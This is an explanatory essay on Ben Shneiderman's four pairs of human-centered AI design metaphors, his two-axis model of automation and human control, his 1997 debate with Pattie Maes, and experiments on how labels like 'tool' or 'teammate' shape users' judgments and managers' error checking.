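# Autonomous agents or human-controlled tools: Ben Shneiderman's four pairs of design metaphors

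## Where the four pairs come from

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Maryland. His field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how designers can make them easier and safer to use. He was the founding director of the university's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, from 1983 to 2000. He is best known for direct manipulation, an interface style with visible objects, quick reversible actions and immediate feedback. Dragging a file into an on-screen trash can is an example. Since 2020 he has argued for what he calls human-centered AI, which means highly automated systems that still leave people in charge.

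That argument includes four pairs of contrasting design metaphors. A design metaphor compares a system to something familiar, and the comparison guides what designers build and what users expect. In each of Shneiderman's pairs, the first metaphor is an independent, human-like actor and the second is equipment under human control.

- An intelligent agent is software that its makers present as knowing, deciding and acting on a user's behalf, such as an assistant that picks and books a flight from a one-line request. A supertool may have just as much automation inside, but the user steers it and experiences it as an instrument. A phone camera is one.
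- A teammate is a machine that its makers present as a partner, sharing goals and coordinating with people as a colleague would. Think of a warehouse robot introduced to the staff as a new co-worker. A tele-bot extends a human operator's perception and action, often at a distance, and stays under that operator's control, as a camera drone does.
- Assured autonomy means independent operation backed by evidence that the machine will stay within safe limits. A driverless shuttle that a city approves after long testing would qualify. A control center is a place or interface from which people watch, direct and correct highly automated systems, like an air-traffic control room.
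- A social robot has a face, a voice or manners that invite people to treat it as a social being; a talking companion robot is the usual case. An active appliance senses and acts by itself on a bounded task, with settings its owner controls. Most kitchens have one, the dishwasher.

In his early 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman recalls writing enthusiastically about artificial intelligence as an undergraduate in mathematics and physics. He changed his mind while teaching data processing at a community college, where he watched students struggle with things that seemed obvious to him. He later learned experimental methods from the psychologist Richard Mayer and began measuring how people perform with programming languages and tools. By 1997 he was publicly debating the computer scientist Pattie Maes over software agents, an early form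 of the first pair.

### Two goals for AI research

The four pairs appeared together in Shneiderman's paper "Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals", published in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* in June 2020. He distinguished two goals of AI research. The emulation goal is to understand human abilities and build machines that match or exceed them. The application goal is to use AI methods to build products and services that many people will use. He regards both as legitimate, but argues that problems arise when developers carry assumptions from emulation research into products meant for wide use. He offered the four pairs as four cases where this happens.

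For example, a researcher who wants to understand walking has good reason to build a two-legged machine, but a company that needs to inspect pipes does not. If its engineers start with a humanoid anyway, they have to design joints and keep the machine balanced for a job that a treaded vehicle can do. In the book chapter that Engadget excerpted as *Hitting the Books*, Shneiderman describes a team whose rescue robot described its camera images to operators in text messages, as a human scout might over a radio, although a photo or video could have given them more detail faster.

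On his project page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Shneiderman says the emulation goal often encouraged people to believe machines should resemble people, when "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable designs" might have served users better.

Shneiderman also cautioned in 2020 that the two goals are simplified and that most people hold mixed views. This barely weakens his argument, since people don't have to be pure emulators for habits of thought from robotics labs to influence product plans. But it makes his diagnosis harder to confirm in any particular case. A humanoid product can fail because its makers copied people, because the motors were too expensive, or because nobody wanted it at that price. Separating these causes requires comparing two designs for the same job, not just listing failed humanoids.

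Shneiderman renamed the goals in his book *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, 2022). The chapter *Science and Innovation Goals* defines the science goal as learning how people perceive, think and move, and how computational agents work, in order to build machines that equal or outdo people at the same tasks. The innovation goal is to develop widely used products and services by applying human-centered AI methods; Shneiderman adds that some would call it the engineering goal. The definitions have hardly changed, except that the second now includes his preferred method with the words "human-centered". "Science" is a more generous name than "emulation", but arguably a less exact one, because much of the work behind usable products, including Shneiderman's own controlled experiments, is science too.

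### How the names changed

Shneiderman took about two years to settle on the four pairs. The middle column below comes from his conference chapter *Human-Centered AI* (2021), subtitled "A New Synthesis".

| June 2020 paper | 2021 conference chapter | 2022 book |
|---|---|---|
| intelligent agent / powerful tool | intelligent agents / supertools | intelligent agents / supertools |
| simulated teammate / teleoperated device | teammates / tele-operated devices | teammates / tele-bots |
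| autonomous system / supervisory control | assured autonomy / supervised autonomy | assured autonomy / control centers |
| humanoid robot / mechanoid appliance | social robots / active appliances | social robots / active appliances |

Shneiderman's names for the metaphors did not change everywhere at once. The slides for *Human-Centered AI* (2021), a talk he gave to the California group BayCHI that June, already have all four final names for the equipment side, while the conference chapter of the same year keeps two older ones. His purpose was more consistent. He wanted to change what people build through his choice of words. In the abstract of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from September 2020, he makes a plea to shift "language, imagery, and metaphors" away from autonomous teammates and towards tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices.

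Replacing "powerful tool" with "supertool" changed the meaning least. "Supertool" is catchier, and Shneiderman applies it widely, from telescopes and bulldozers to the Bloomberg Terminal, the computer system financial traders use to follow markets. The term was originally half of the first pair, but it is now sometimes used for the whole tool side of the four pairs. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, Angelique Taylor's review of the book, lists tele-bots and control centers as examples of supertools, and Shneiderman ends his chapter on tele-bots by hoping that users will appreciate them "as supertools".

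The newer term "tele-bot" includes the idea of a robot again, but it doesn't make clear that a person is operating the machine, as "teleoperated device" did. Shneiderman therefore has to explain that he uses it "to suggest human controlled devices". The newer term is a better fit for machines that do a good deal by themselves. He counts drones as tele-bots even though they can hover, return to their take-off point and follow a chosen route without anyone at the controls.

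The third name changed the most, from "supervisory control" to "supervised autonomy" to "control center." Supervisory control is an old engineering term for an arrangement in which people set goals and intervene while machines carry out the detailed actions. "Supervised autonomy" kept the idea of a supervisor but took its noun from the opposing side of the pair. "Control center" dropped that noun and added something concrete, a room or screen with people at it, but it no longer describes who does what. The staff of a room full of displays may have real power over a machine or may only be able to watch it. The pair has also become lopsided, because it now contrasts a property of machines with a place.

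Shneiderman first paired "humanoid robot" with "mechanoid appliance", a contrast in looks. He later changed the pair to "social robot" and "active appliance", which both describe behavior. The later contrast is probably better, because a speaker with no face can still chat like a friend, and a dishwasher with eyes painted on it is still an appliance. But he also shortened the 2020 term "simulated teammate" to "teammate", dropping a useful word that expressed doubt about whether a machine can be one.

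In 2020 Shneiderman hoped that the pairs would help designers find "compromise designs", which take features from both sides. By 2021 he was writing of "combined designs". The new term suggests that features can be combined without either side giving something up, which fits his claim that control and automation can rise together. The two sides do not contribute equally, though. For robots, he describes taking limited but mature and proven features of the teammate model and embedding them in devices that people operate directly or from a distance, so the result is still a tele-bot. In *Book Review* (2022), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, the reviewer finds considerable overlap among the four pairs and notes that Shneiderman "likes one better than the other" in each. The pairs are best read as a recommendation,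 with the human-like side described by someone who mostly wants designers to move away from it.

The four pairs make up the third of five parts in Shneiderman's outline of *Human-Centered AI* (2021), and each pair has its own chapter, from 13 to 16. The first part covers what the term "human-centered AI" means and how people differ from computers, and the second presents the framework of control and automation. The fourth covers governance (engineering practice, safety culture, independent oversight and regulation), and the fifth covers future work. Every part ends with a "skeptic's corner", in which Shneiderman raises objections to what he has just argued. The 2025 edition keeps the 2022 chapter titles for the pairs.

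### Control and automation on separate axes

The framework in the second part predates the four pairs by a few months, and the preference for equipment relies on it. Shneiderman set it out in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a draft paper dated 10 February 2020, in which he argued against using a single scale.

The best-known version of that scale comes from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 listed ten levels from full human control to full computer automation. The Society of Automotive Engineers later defined six levels for cars, from no automation (0) to automated driving in every situation a human driver could handle (5). On a scale like this, a designer picks one point, more automation always means less human control, and full automation looks like the goal. Shneiderman admits that his own textbook included the same one-dimensional scale. The slides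 for his 2021 talk show that the textbook's wording changed from "Balancing automation & human control" in the first edition (1986) to "Ensuring human control while increasing automation" in the sixth (2016).

He replaces the line with a grid. Automation runs from low to high along the horizontal axis and human control from low to high up the vertical one. That leaves four corners:

- Low on both: clocks, mousetraps, music boxes and, grimly, land mines.
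- High automation, low control: airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which must act before any person could.
- High control, low automation: riding a bicycle or playing the piano, where doing it oneself is the point.
- High on both: the phone camera and the elevator.

The camera is Shneiderman's most convincing case against a single scale from "human" to "computer". It automatically sets focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The photographer still frames the picture, zooms, chooses the moment, and can tap the screen when the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. The camera is more automated than a manual one, but it also gives most people more control over the picture they end up with, so no single point on the scale describes it.

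Shneiderman does not want every device in the top right corner of the grid, and he leaves the airbag where it is. He also marks two danger zones at the grid's edges. One is for excessive automation, where he places the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The other is for excessive human control, which he recommends guarding against with interlocks that block harmful actions. For example, a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit, and a pilot cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

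On 10 February, the label in the top right corner was "Trusted, Reliable & Safe". It became "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy" in the revision of 23 February, also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Shneiderman explains that he changed it because people may trust a system that is not trustworthy.

Defenders of the older scale have a partial answer. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the ten levels, and in 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated at one stage and only slightly at another. This makes the camera look less paradoxical, since it automates focusing but leaves the choice of picture to the photographer. Shneiderman acknowledges the refinement but thinks it still conveys that full automation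 is the goal. He may be right about how people read the levels, but part of what he describes as high control together with high automation is a sensible division of subtasks.

A harder problem is that neither axis has a unit. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future research, so for now placing a device on the axes is a matter of judgment. For example, an elevator passenger chooses a floor and can follow the lit button and the floor display, while the machinery does everything else. Shneiderman puts the elevator in the corner for high human control. He puts the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation with inadequate control, yet a passenger who tells a car where to go has made much the same kind of choice. There are better grounds for trusting the elevator, which has a standardized shaft, clear feedback, redundant safety systems and override controls for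 firefighters. Those are good reasons to prefer it, but most concern predictability and safety. Only the overrides, and to some extent the feedback, give anyone more control.

The pairs do not match the grid exactly either. In his 2021 slides, Shneiderman classifies the implanted pacemaker as an active appliance, one of his four preferred metaphors, but also places it in the corner of the grid with little human control.

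### Four ways to deliver pain relief

Shneiderman's fullest worked example, in both the February 2020 draft and his talks, is a device that gives pain medication to patients who are recovering from surgery, have severe cancer or are in hospice care. He designs it four times, once for each corner.

The simplest version is a morphine drip bag, which delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. It is low on both axes because neither a person nor the device adjusts the dose.

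Adding automation alone produces an automatic dispenser, which varies the dose by time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. Shneiderman points out that these sensors do not assess perceived pain. This is the most important information, and the patient has no way to enter it into the machine.

The third design instead adds control by letting the patient squeeze a trigger to get a dose. Unlimited doses would be dangerous, so an interlock blocks further doses for a lockout period, typically six to ten minutes, and caps the total dose over one to four hours. Hospitals already use such devices for what is called patient-controlled analgesia. Shneiderman cites evidence that they are safe and effective with good design and management, but notes dangers for young and old patients.

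For the top right corner, Shneiderman keeps the trigger and adds machine learning, which sets the dose from data about the patient and the disease while preventing an overdose. Patients can find out how the device works and why limits on the medication matter. Staff at a hospital control center monitor hundreds of the devices at once, deal with power failures, review the records of what each device did and collect data for the next generation of devices. In his slides, he calls this the "patient-guided & clinician-monitored system". The design is a proposal, and he reports no trial comparing it with the simpler trigger.

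The fourth design also combines two of his metaphors, an active appliance at the bedside and a control center down the hall, which changes what "high human control" means. In the third design, the patient decides when a dose comes, limited only by a timer and a cap. In the fourth, the patient still asks for a dose, but an algorithm sets the amount and clinicians watch. The patient and staff together have more control than in the third design, though the patient's own share may well be smaller.

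## How a metaphor changes what gets built and how it is used

Shneiderman wants designers to change their words because he thinks the words influence design choices, which in turn affect users. Suppose a company decides its next product will be a "teammate". Its designers give the software a name, a chat window and the freedom to act without asking. The name and chat window lead users to expect a colleague's judgment, so they check its work less. They blame the software when it makes a mistake, and they are disappointed when it can't do something a colleague could.

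Users can also encounter a metaphor that had no effect on the design. For example, a manager can introduce the same software to the staff as a tool or as a teammate. A metaphor's direct effect on users is much easier to study than its effect on design, because researchers only have to write two descriptions of one system and compare how people respond. To study the effect on design, they would need to recruit designers and wait for them to build something.

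### Five questions that a metaphor answers

A metaphor affects a design by suggesting answers to practical questions. The table lists five, with the answers for a small photo editor. Either version of the editor could use the same AI model, which can find people in a picture, remove them and fill in the background.

| Question | Built as an agent | Built as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and starts an action? | The user types "make this look better" and the software decides what to change. | The user taps a person in the picture and presses "Remove". |
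| What does the user see? | A finished picture and a friendly message | An outline around the selection, a preview and some sliders |
| How can the user intervene or undo? | By typing another request or going back to the original | By redrawing the outline, moving a slider or undoing one step |
| Who answers for failure? | Users tend to say that the assistant got it wrong. | Users tend to say that they pressed the wrong thing, or that the tool is faulty. |
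| What is measured as success? | How often users accept the first result | How quickly and accurately users get the picture they wanted |

A user might want to remove a stranger from a family picture on a beach, and the model might mistake the grandmother's hand for part of the stranger. In the tool version, the outline includes the hand, and the user can correct the outline before pressing the button. In the agent version, the user gets a finished picture and has to notice that a hand is missing. If the company measures success by how many pictures users accept, it counts overlooked errors as successes.

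The tool version follows the rule "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution", which McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, takes from a 2022 piece by Shneiderman and the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The rule allows for strong automation. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, puts graphic design software beside the digital camera in the top right corner of Shneiderman's grid, where automation is high.

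The answers in each column usually occur together, but they don't have to. An agent could show its plan and wait for approval, and a tool could fix red eyes as soon as the user imports a picture. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary "AI employee" called Heath Ledger that handles a company's incoming invoices. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, and it can schedule routine invoices by itself, but it can't release a payment until a human manager approves it. Heath Ledger is thus presented as a colleague but has the kind of human control over payments that Shneiderman asks for in a tool.

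Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, similarly separates who starts an action from who has final authority. In Xu's comparison, older software acts only when a person starts it, whereas people and AI systems can both start actions, with people keeping final authority. A designer therefore has to make two separate choices. A label may change whom users blame for a failure, but it doesn't decide who is legally or professionally responsible.

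### Changing the description and keeping the system

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues showed experimentally that changing a system's description can change how people judge the same system. Participants planned a trip from Montreal with what they believed was a chatbot. The replies came from one of five hired customer-support workers, who used a fixed database of flights and hotels. Before the chat, participants read that the bot was modeled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, except for a control group that read no metaphor. The workers didn't know which description a participant had seen. The analysis covered 140 participants.

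The researchers chose the four metaphors because other people had rated them high or low on competence and warmth. Before the chat, participants who read a low-competence metaphor expected the bot to be less usable than those who read a high-competence one did (2.41 against 3.10 on a five-point scale). After the chat, they rated it more usable than the other group did (4.02 against 3.58). They were also more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42), and the competence of the metaphor accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in those answers. The conversations showed no significant differences in vocabulary.

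Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system by the gap between what they expected and what they got, and forgive less when they expected a lot. Even the high-competence group rated the bot above its own expectations, so the results fit pleasant surprise better than disappointment. Warmth had a different effect. People who had read that the bot was warm were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85) and wrote more to it, about 101 words per conversation instead of 82.

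A second experiment, with 120 participants, used five metaphors that ranged from toddler to trained professional. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional, but the four metaphors other than the toddler did not differ significantly from one another. Underselling the bot therefore clearly helped only when it was extreme. Low-competence metaphors also attracted less interest from new users. When 80 other people read a description without using the bot, their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the high-competence metaphors and 1.50 for the low ones. A company that wants new customers thus has a reason to describe its bot as an expert, even if a humbler description would keep more of them.

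These results are weaker evidence about Shneiderman's pairs than they may seem, because every metaphor tested was a person, such as a toddler or a travel executive. The experiments support describing a system modestly, but they didn't test whether "tool" would have done better than these human metaphors. The chats also lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, and a person stood in for the AI.

Later work replaced the hidden human with a real language model. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that a mental health chatbot was caring, others that it was manipulative and others that it had no motive. They all used the same chatbot, and most of those who expected it to be caring said afterward that it was.

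### Tool, companion and teammate

More recent experiments compare human-like descriptions with tool-like ones. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or no video. One video explained how the models predict the next word, one presented them as tools for jobs such as summarizing text, and one presented them as companions. All three videos had the same narrator, style and introduction. Participants then rated, from one to seven, how fully the models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

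The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Most people remained skeptical that the models have minds. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later in a second experiment with 604 new participants. This time people also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. The videos made no difference to how much people relied on Theta overall. But people who had watched the explanation of word prediction relied on Theta less when its answers were inconsistent, an effect that the video calling the technology a tool did not have.

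*What's in a Name?* (2026), by Alexandra Harris-Watson, Changyoon Byun and Lindsay Larson, is about the word "teammate". In one of their experiments, 505 students read about an AI system that was joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate", but they did not use a real system. The "teammate" label led students to credit the AI with more ability to plan and pursue goals, and students who did so also expected it to be more useful.

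But once the researchers accounted for beliefs about the AI's mind, calling it a teammate lowered its perceived usefulness (an estimate of −0.27), its ease of interaction (−0.42) and students' intention to use it (−0.35). The label's positive effect through beliefs about planning was only about 0.1 on each measure. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, Harris-Watson suggests that the word may make people feel devalued by their organization. The alternative label also matters. When 485 other students read about a newcomer called either "teammate" or "support", the difference in how much planning ability they saw in the AI narrowly missed statistical significance.

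Some labels do not change even how people see the AI. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI system described as either a tool or a teammate. Participants then rated the system from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average was 28 after the tool text and 31 after the teammate text, which is not a significant difference. People who saw the AI as a teammate, whichever text they had read, did report a much stronger sense of team spirit. But this is weak evidence that seeing the AI as a teammate causes team spirit, because the two questionnaires overlap. One covers whether the person and the AI form a social unit, and the other covers whether they have a good relationship.

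*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar result from games in which people decided how much to contribute to a group. Some players had a teammate labeled an AI, and others had one labeled a human. Trust and perceived fairness were about the same either way. The group's behavior predicted cooperation, but the label did not. Players with the AI teammate felt slightly less pressure to match the others and, despite its label, regarded it as more of a tool than a teammate.

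Many people already seem to think of AI as a tool, at least at work. If so, the word "tool" mostly confirms what they believe, while a human-like word can change their minds. This gives Shneiderman a reason to discourage "companion" and "teammate", but it also means he should expect little from replacing a neutral name with "supertool".

A system's behavior may matter more than its label. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tokadlı and Dorneich in which people rated an AI system as more like a teammate when it gave cues about its actions inside the shared work environment than when it ran separately on a screen. This is evidence that a system's interface affects what people expect of it, which experiments on labels don't test.

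### When managers check the work

Employers have more reason to care whether people catch an AI's mistakes than what people believe about its mind. Wiles and colleagues tested whether managers in human resources and finance catch such mistakes. Of the 1,261 managers who took their first survey, 31 percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organization lists AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. The experiment's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, dates it to January 2026, after the survey. The final analysis covered 813 managers.

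Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee.

Across all the managers, the description made no significant difference to any main outcome. But among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on an organization chart, those who reviewed ALEX-3's work caught a smaller share of errors than those who reviewed the tool's work, by about 7 percentage points from a base of 37 percent. They also assigned about 9 points out of 100 less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming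 a spreadsheet Steve, after which a person may sooner or later believe that Steve made the mistake.

The same managers asked for a second review in about 72 percent of cases instead of 50. Asking cost them money if they had already found most of the errors, and paid off if they had not. Although they checked less well than the managers in the tool group, their choices matched their actual performance more often, so they were better at judging when someone else should check. In an organization with good second reviewers, this might undo part of the harm. Wiles and colleagues are more concerned, and recommend review standards that stop people from passing the work on instead of checking it.

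The subgroup result is provisional. If the survey's 23 percent also applies to the 813 participants, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people, spread over three conditions. Managers were not randomly assigned to organizations with AI on the organizational chart, and these organizations are larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues found that neither company size nor AI use explained the pattern. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is also statistically weaker than the evidence for missed errors and extra reviews.

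The descriptions also differed in more than a word, so the experiment tested a whole role, including who did the work. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had made the drafts with it. ALEX-3 had a name, a place on the org chart and six months on the team. These details alone probably don't explain the drop, because the human Alex had them too, and managers missed no more errors in his work than in the tool's. But managers in the tool group were checking drafts described as their own, while those who read about ALEX-3 were checking someone else's.

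The consulting firm BCG, where several of the researchers work, published a summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) that leaves out one of these limits. The summary states that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors and refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers, but it does not mention that the effect appeared only in organizations that already had AI on their charts.

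### What is known about designers

These experiments all studied users and reviewers. They support the claim that a label can change what people believe about a system, and to a lesser extent how they treat it. Shneiderman also claims that metaphors change what designers choose to build, but there is much less evidence for this. He words the claim cautiously, writing in a 2021 passage quoted by McCarthy that the teammate metaphor "seems to encourage designers to emulate human abilities". His examples, such as the rescue robot that sent text messages, fit the metaphor but don't show that the designers would have built something else if they had started from a different one.

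Tong says that a team that believes it is building a tool will put human control and explainability first, while one that believes it is building a partner may favor autonomy and fluent conversation. This is plausible, but Tong offers no data on design teams. The influence could also run the other way, if a team that already wants to build an autonomous product chooses the word "partner" because it fits. Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment instead of comparing companies because they saw the same problem with employers, who choose both their AI systems and the words for them.

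Their survey also suggests that "tool" and "teammate" are less exclusive than Shneiderman's pairs imply. Among managers whose organizations list AI agents on a chart, 51 percent said that their organization presents AI as a teammate and 76 percent said as a tool, so many must have chosen both. In organizations without AI on the chart, the figures were 24 and 56 percent.

The idea that metaphors direct researchers' attention has somewhat better support. McCarthy lists questions that researchers came to by thinking of AI as a teammate: how team members signal their intentions, how trust grows or fades, and whether every member needs the same understanding of who is in charge. Some of these researchers used teams of people and dogs as their model. A search dog has abilities that its handler lacks, and nobody expects it to talk. A designer who models a "teammate" on a dog could therefore build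 something quite unlike a human. McCarthy reports that critics accuse supporters of the tool view of confusing "a teammate of humans" with "a human teammate".

Researchers could test the metaphor's effect directly by giving the photo-editing model to several design teams, with the same brief and deadline, and telling half of them to build an agent and half to build a tool. Judges who did not know the instructions could then check each prototype for previews, ways to undo a step and measures of success. If the two sets of prototypes looked alike, changing the metaphor would change little for users except the label.

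McCarthy advises assuming that users will see an AI system as a teammate whatever its makers call it, since people attribute minds to machines with very little prompting. The results from Hoffmann and colleagues and from the contribution games suggest otherwise, at least for software at work. But if McCarthy is right about systems that talk fluently, a company can't make its photo agent safe by renaming it a tool and would have to add the outline, the preview and the undo button.

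## Intelligent agents and supertools

The contrast between agents and tools goes back to two public debates in early 1997 between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. Maes wanted software that would learn what people liked and act for them, while Shneiderman wanted displays clear enough that people could easily do things themselves. The first debate took place in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and the second in March at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction in Atlanta. A magazine printed excerpts later that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

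### Maes's case for delegation

Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that knows one person's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while that person does other things, and adapts as their interests change. She avoided "intelligent agent", which she thought caused even more confusion than "agent" alone.

Maes argued that interfaces had not kept up with changes in computing. Twenty years earlier, a file was in a particular place because its user had put it there, whereas the web changed constantly and nobody organized it. Its users had little training (many couldn't program a video recorder), and they had more and more to keep track of. Overloaded people delegate work to students or personal assistants, and she expected them to delegate it to software too.

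Her laboratory had already built several such agents. Letizia tracked a person's web browsing and searched ahead through the links on the current page. It might point someone who often read about scuba diving to a page about diving in Florida a few clicks away. Kasbah was a marketplace where agents traded second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could instruct an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and bargain hard until the two months allowed for the sale were nearly over.

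Maes's best argument was about car repair. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still wouldn't repair it, because she didn't want to. She accepted that she would never learn about engines and that the mechanic would control the details. Improving interfaces wouldn't refute this argument, because it already assumes a perfect one.

But she also required that users understand what an agent did and be able to take back control. She worked on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

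### Shneiderman's case for control

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, the interface style he had named in 1982. The University of Maryland's *About Ben Shneiderman* lists its three principles:

- The objects and actions that matter stay visible, with meaningful visual metaphors.
- People act physically or press labeled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
- Actions are quick, take effect in small steps and can be reversed, and their results appear immediately.

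In the debate, Shneiderman demonstrated what this could do with large collections of data. FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. When a user moved a slider to exclude long films, the display changed within a tenth of a second, and once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and the number of days until a decision about their treatment. Some of the dots formed lines that looked like a software bug, but clicking on them showed groups of young people brought in on the same day, in the same county, for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people can see so quickly.

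Shneiderman also argued that people can take responsibility for their decisions when they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next. Talk of intelligent, autonomous agents, in his view, makes the computer sound like the responsible party. He thought such talk also misled designers, who put their effort into the algorithm and neglected the interface. The press release for CHI 97 (1997) also claimed that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

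Maes replied that she and Shneiderman were solving different problems. His users were mostly professionals working with well-organized data, while hers were occasional users dealing with the web. This was a fair criticism, since FilmFinder relies on every film having a year, a length and a popularity score, and web pages had no comparable data.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that the most successful ones were almost invisible. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to her and accepted that adaptive algorithms could be useful "below the table", under a predictable interface. In a car, for example, the engine adjusts itself in many ways, but the driver only has to press the pedal.

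Maes and Shneiderman both claimed Firefly as an example of their own approach. Firefly, from a company Maes had co-founded, recommended entertainment by comparing people's tastes. Shneiderman said he had searched its website for agents and found none, and that he liked its clickable interface. Maes answered that there was still an agent, which monitored preferences and made suggestions. The table applies the five design questions to what each of them said.

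| Question | Maes's software agent | Shneiderman's direct manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and starts an action? | The user has interests or gives broad instructions, and the agent acts when it finds something relevant. | The user does both. |
| What does the user see? | Suggestions, usually inside an ordinary interface | An overview of all the options, with details on request |
| How can the user intervene or undo? | By bypassing the agent and using the interface directly | By moving a control back or reversing the last action |
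| Who answers for failure? | The person who delegated the task | The operator or the programmer |
| What is measured as success? | Whether the job is done well enough and saves the user time | Learning time, speed, errors and how well users remember the system, with satisfaction second |

Neither held the computer responsible. They disagreed mainly over who starts an action and whether people should spend time on a task they would rather hand over.

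### What the algorithm decides in a supertool

Shneiderman's later examples of supertools follow the compromise he offered in 1997, with adaptive algorithms underneath and a predictable interface on top. Cameras were already part of the argument then, as Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During the debate a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took pictures with that camera, and almost all of them were unusable because it focused on whatever was in the center of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for how he used it, and possibly the manufacturer for poor feedback.

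Wexelblat couldn't see the mistake in time, whereas a photographer using a phone can see on the screen where the camera's algorithm has set the focus and correct it with a tap. The photographer also still decides what to shoot and when.

A navigation app estimates travel times and selects a few routes. The driver stays in charge of the trip, because they choose the destination and the route and can leave that route at any point. But the algorithm decides which routes to list. If it leaves out a slower coastal road, a driver who would enjoy that road has to know about it already.

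In recommender systems, an algorithm ranks items such as songs or products to suggest to the user. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) gives two examples of controls from Shneiderman's book: sliders for choosing music and checkboxes for narrowing a search in an online shop. The checkbox is easier to understand, because a shopper who ticks "size 9" can see whether the remaining shoes are size 9. A music slider changes the input to a ranking that the listener can't inspect. Shneiderman has warned that malicious actors can manipulate recommenders to influence purchases and elections, and he hopes more user control would limit this. A tempo slider would do little to prevent such manipulation, since it doesn't show who benefits from the ranking.

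His keynote slides also list autocompletion, spelling correction and the Bloomberg Terminal as supertools. The Terminal collects prices and news, calculates figures such as bond yields, and sends alerts. Traders decide which markets to watch, what to compare and what to buy. The Terminal is an odd example of Shneiderman's principles, because experienced users open many of its screens by typing short codes from memory. Beginners find this hard, and experts put up with it because it's fast. The Terminal suits the kind of trained professional that Maes said Shneiderman had in mind.

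### A control panel for chatbots

In 1997 Shneiderman said that natural language interaction had not succeeded and that direct manipulation was "the surviving technology". The success of chatbots has since shown that he was wrong about natural language. He now wants to add direct manipulation to chatbots, and he explained how in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* on April 30, 2026.

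Shneiderman complains that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude start with a blank box. In his proposal, a user would still begin by typing a request, such as one for a coming-of-age story about a teenage boy in Seattle in 1960. The user could then tick choices for goal, style, tone and format in four lists below the box, such as "fiction", "conversational", "optimistic" and "paragraphs". Further panels would depend on the request, and AI could set the defaults and recommend options.

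Shneiderman gives three main reasons for this design. Recognizing an option in a list is easier than recalling that it exists. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. Users can also reverse a choice easily, for example by changing "optimistic" to "sarcastic", which encourages them to explore. And an interface that doesn't suggest a human-like agent makes it clearer that the user is responsible for the result.

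He reports no user test of the panel, although in 1997 he pleaded with designers of agents to study real users doing real tasks, through experiments, usability studies or simple observation. Instead, he points to successful panels on airline, hotel and restaurant-reservation websites. But an airline knows in advance that every customer needs a date and a destination, while people ask chatbots for almost anything, so a fixed panel will often offer them the wrong choices.

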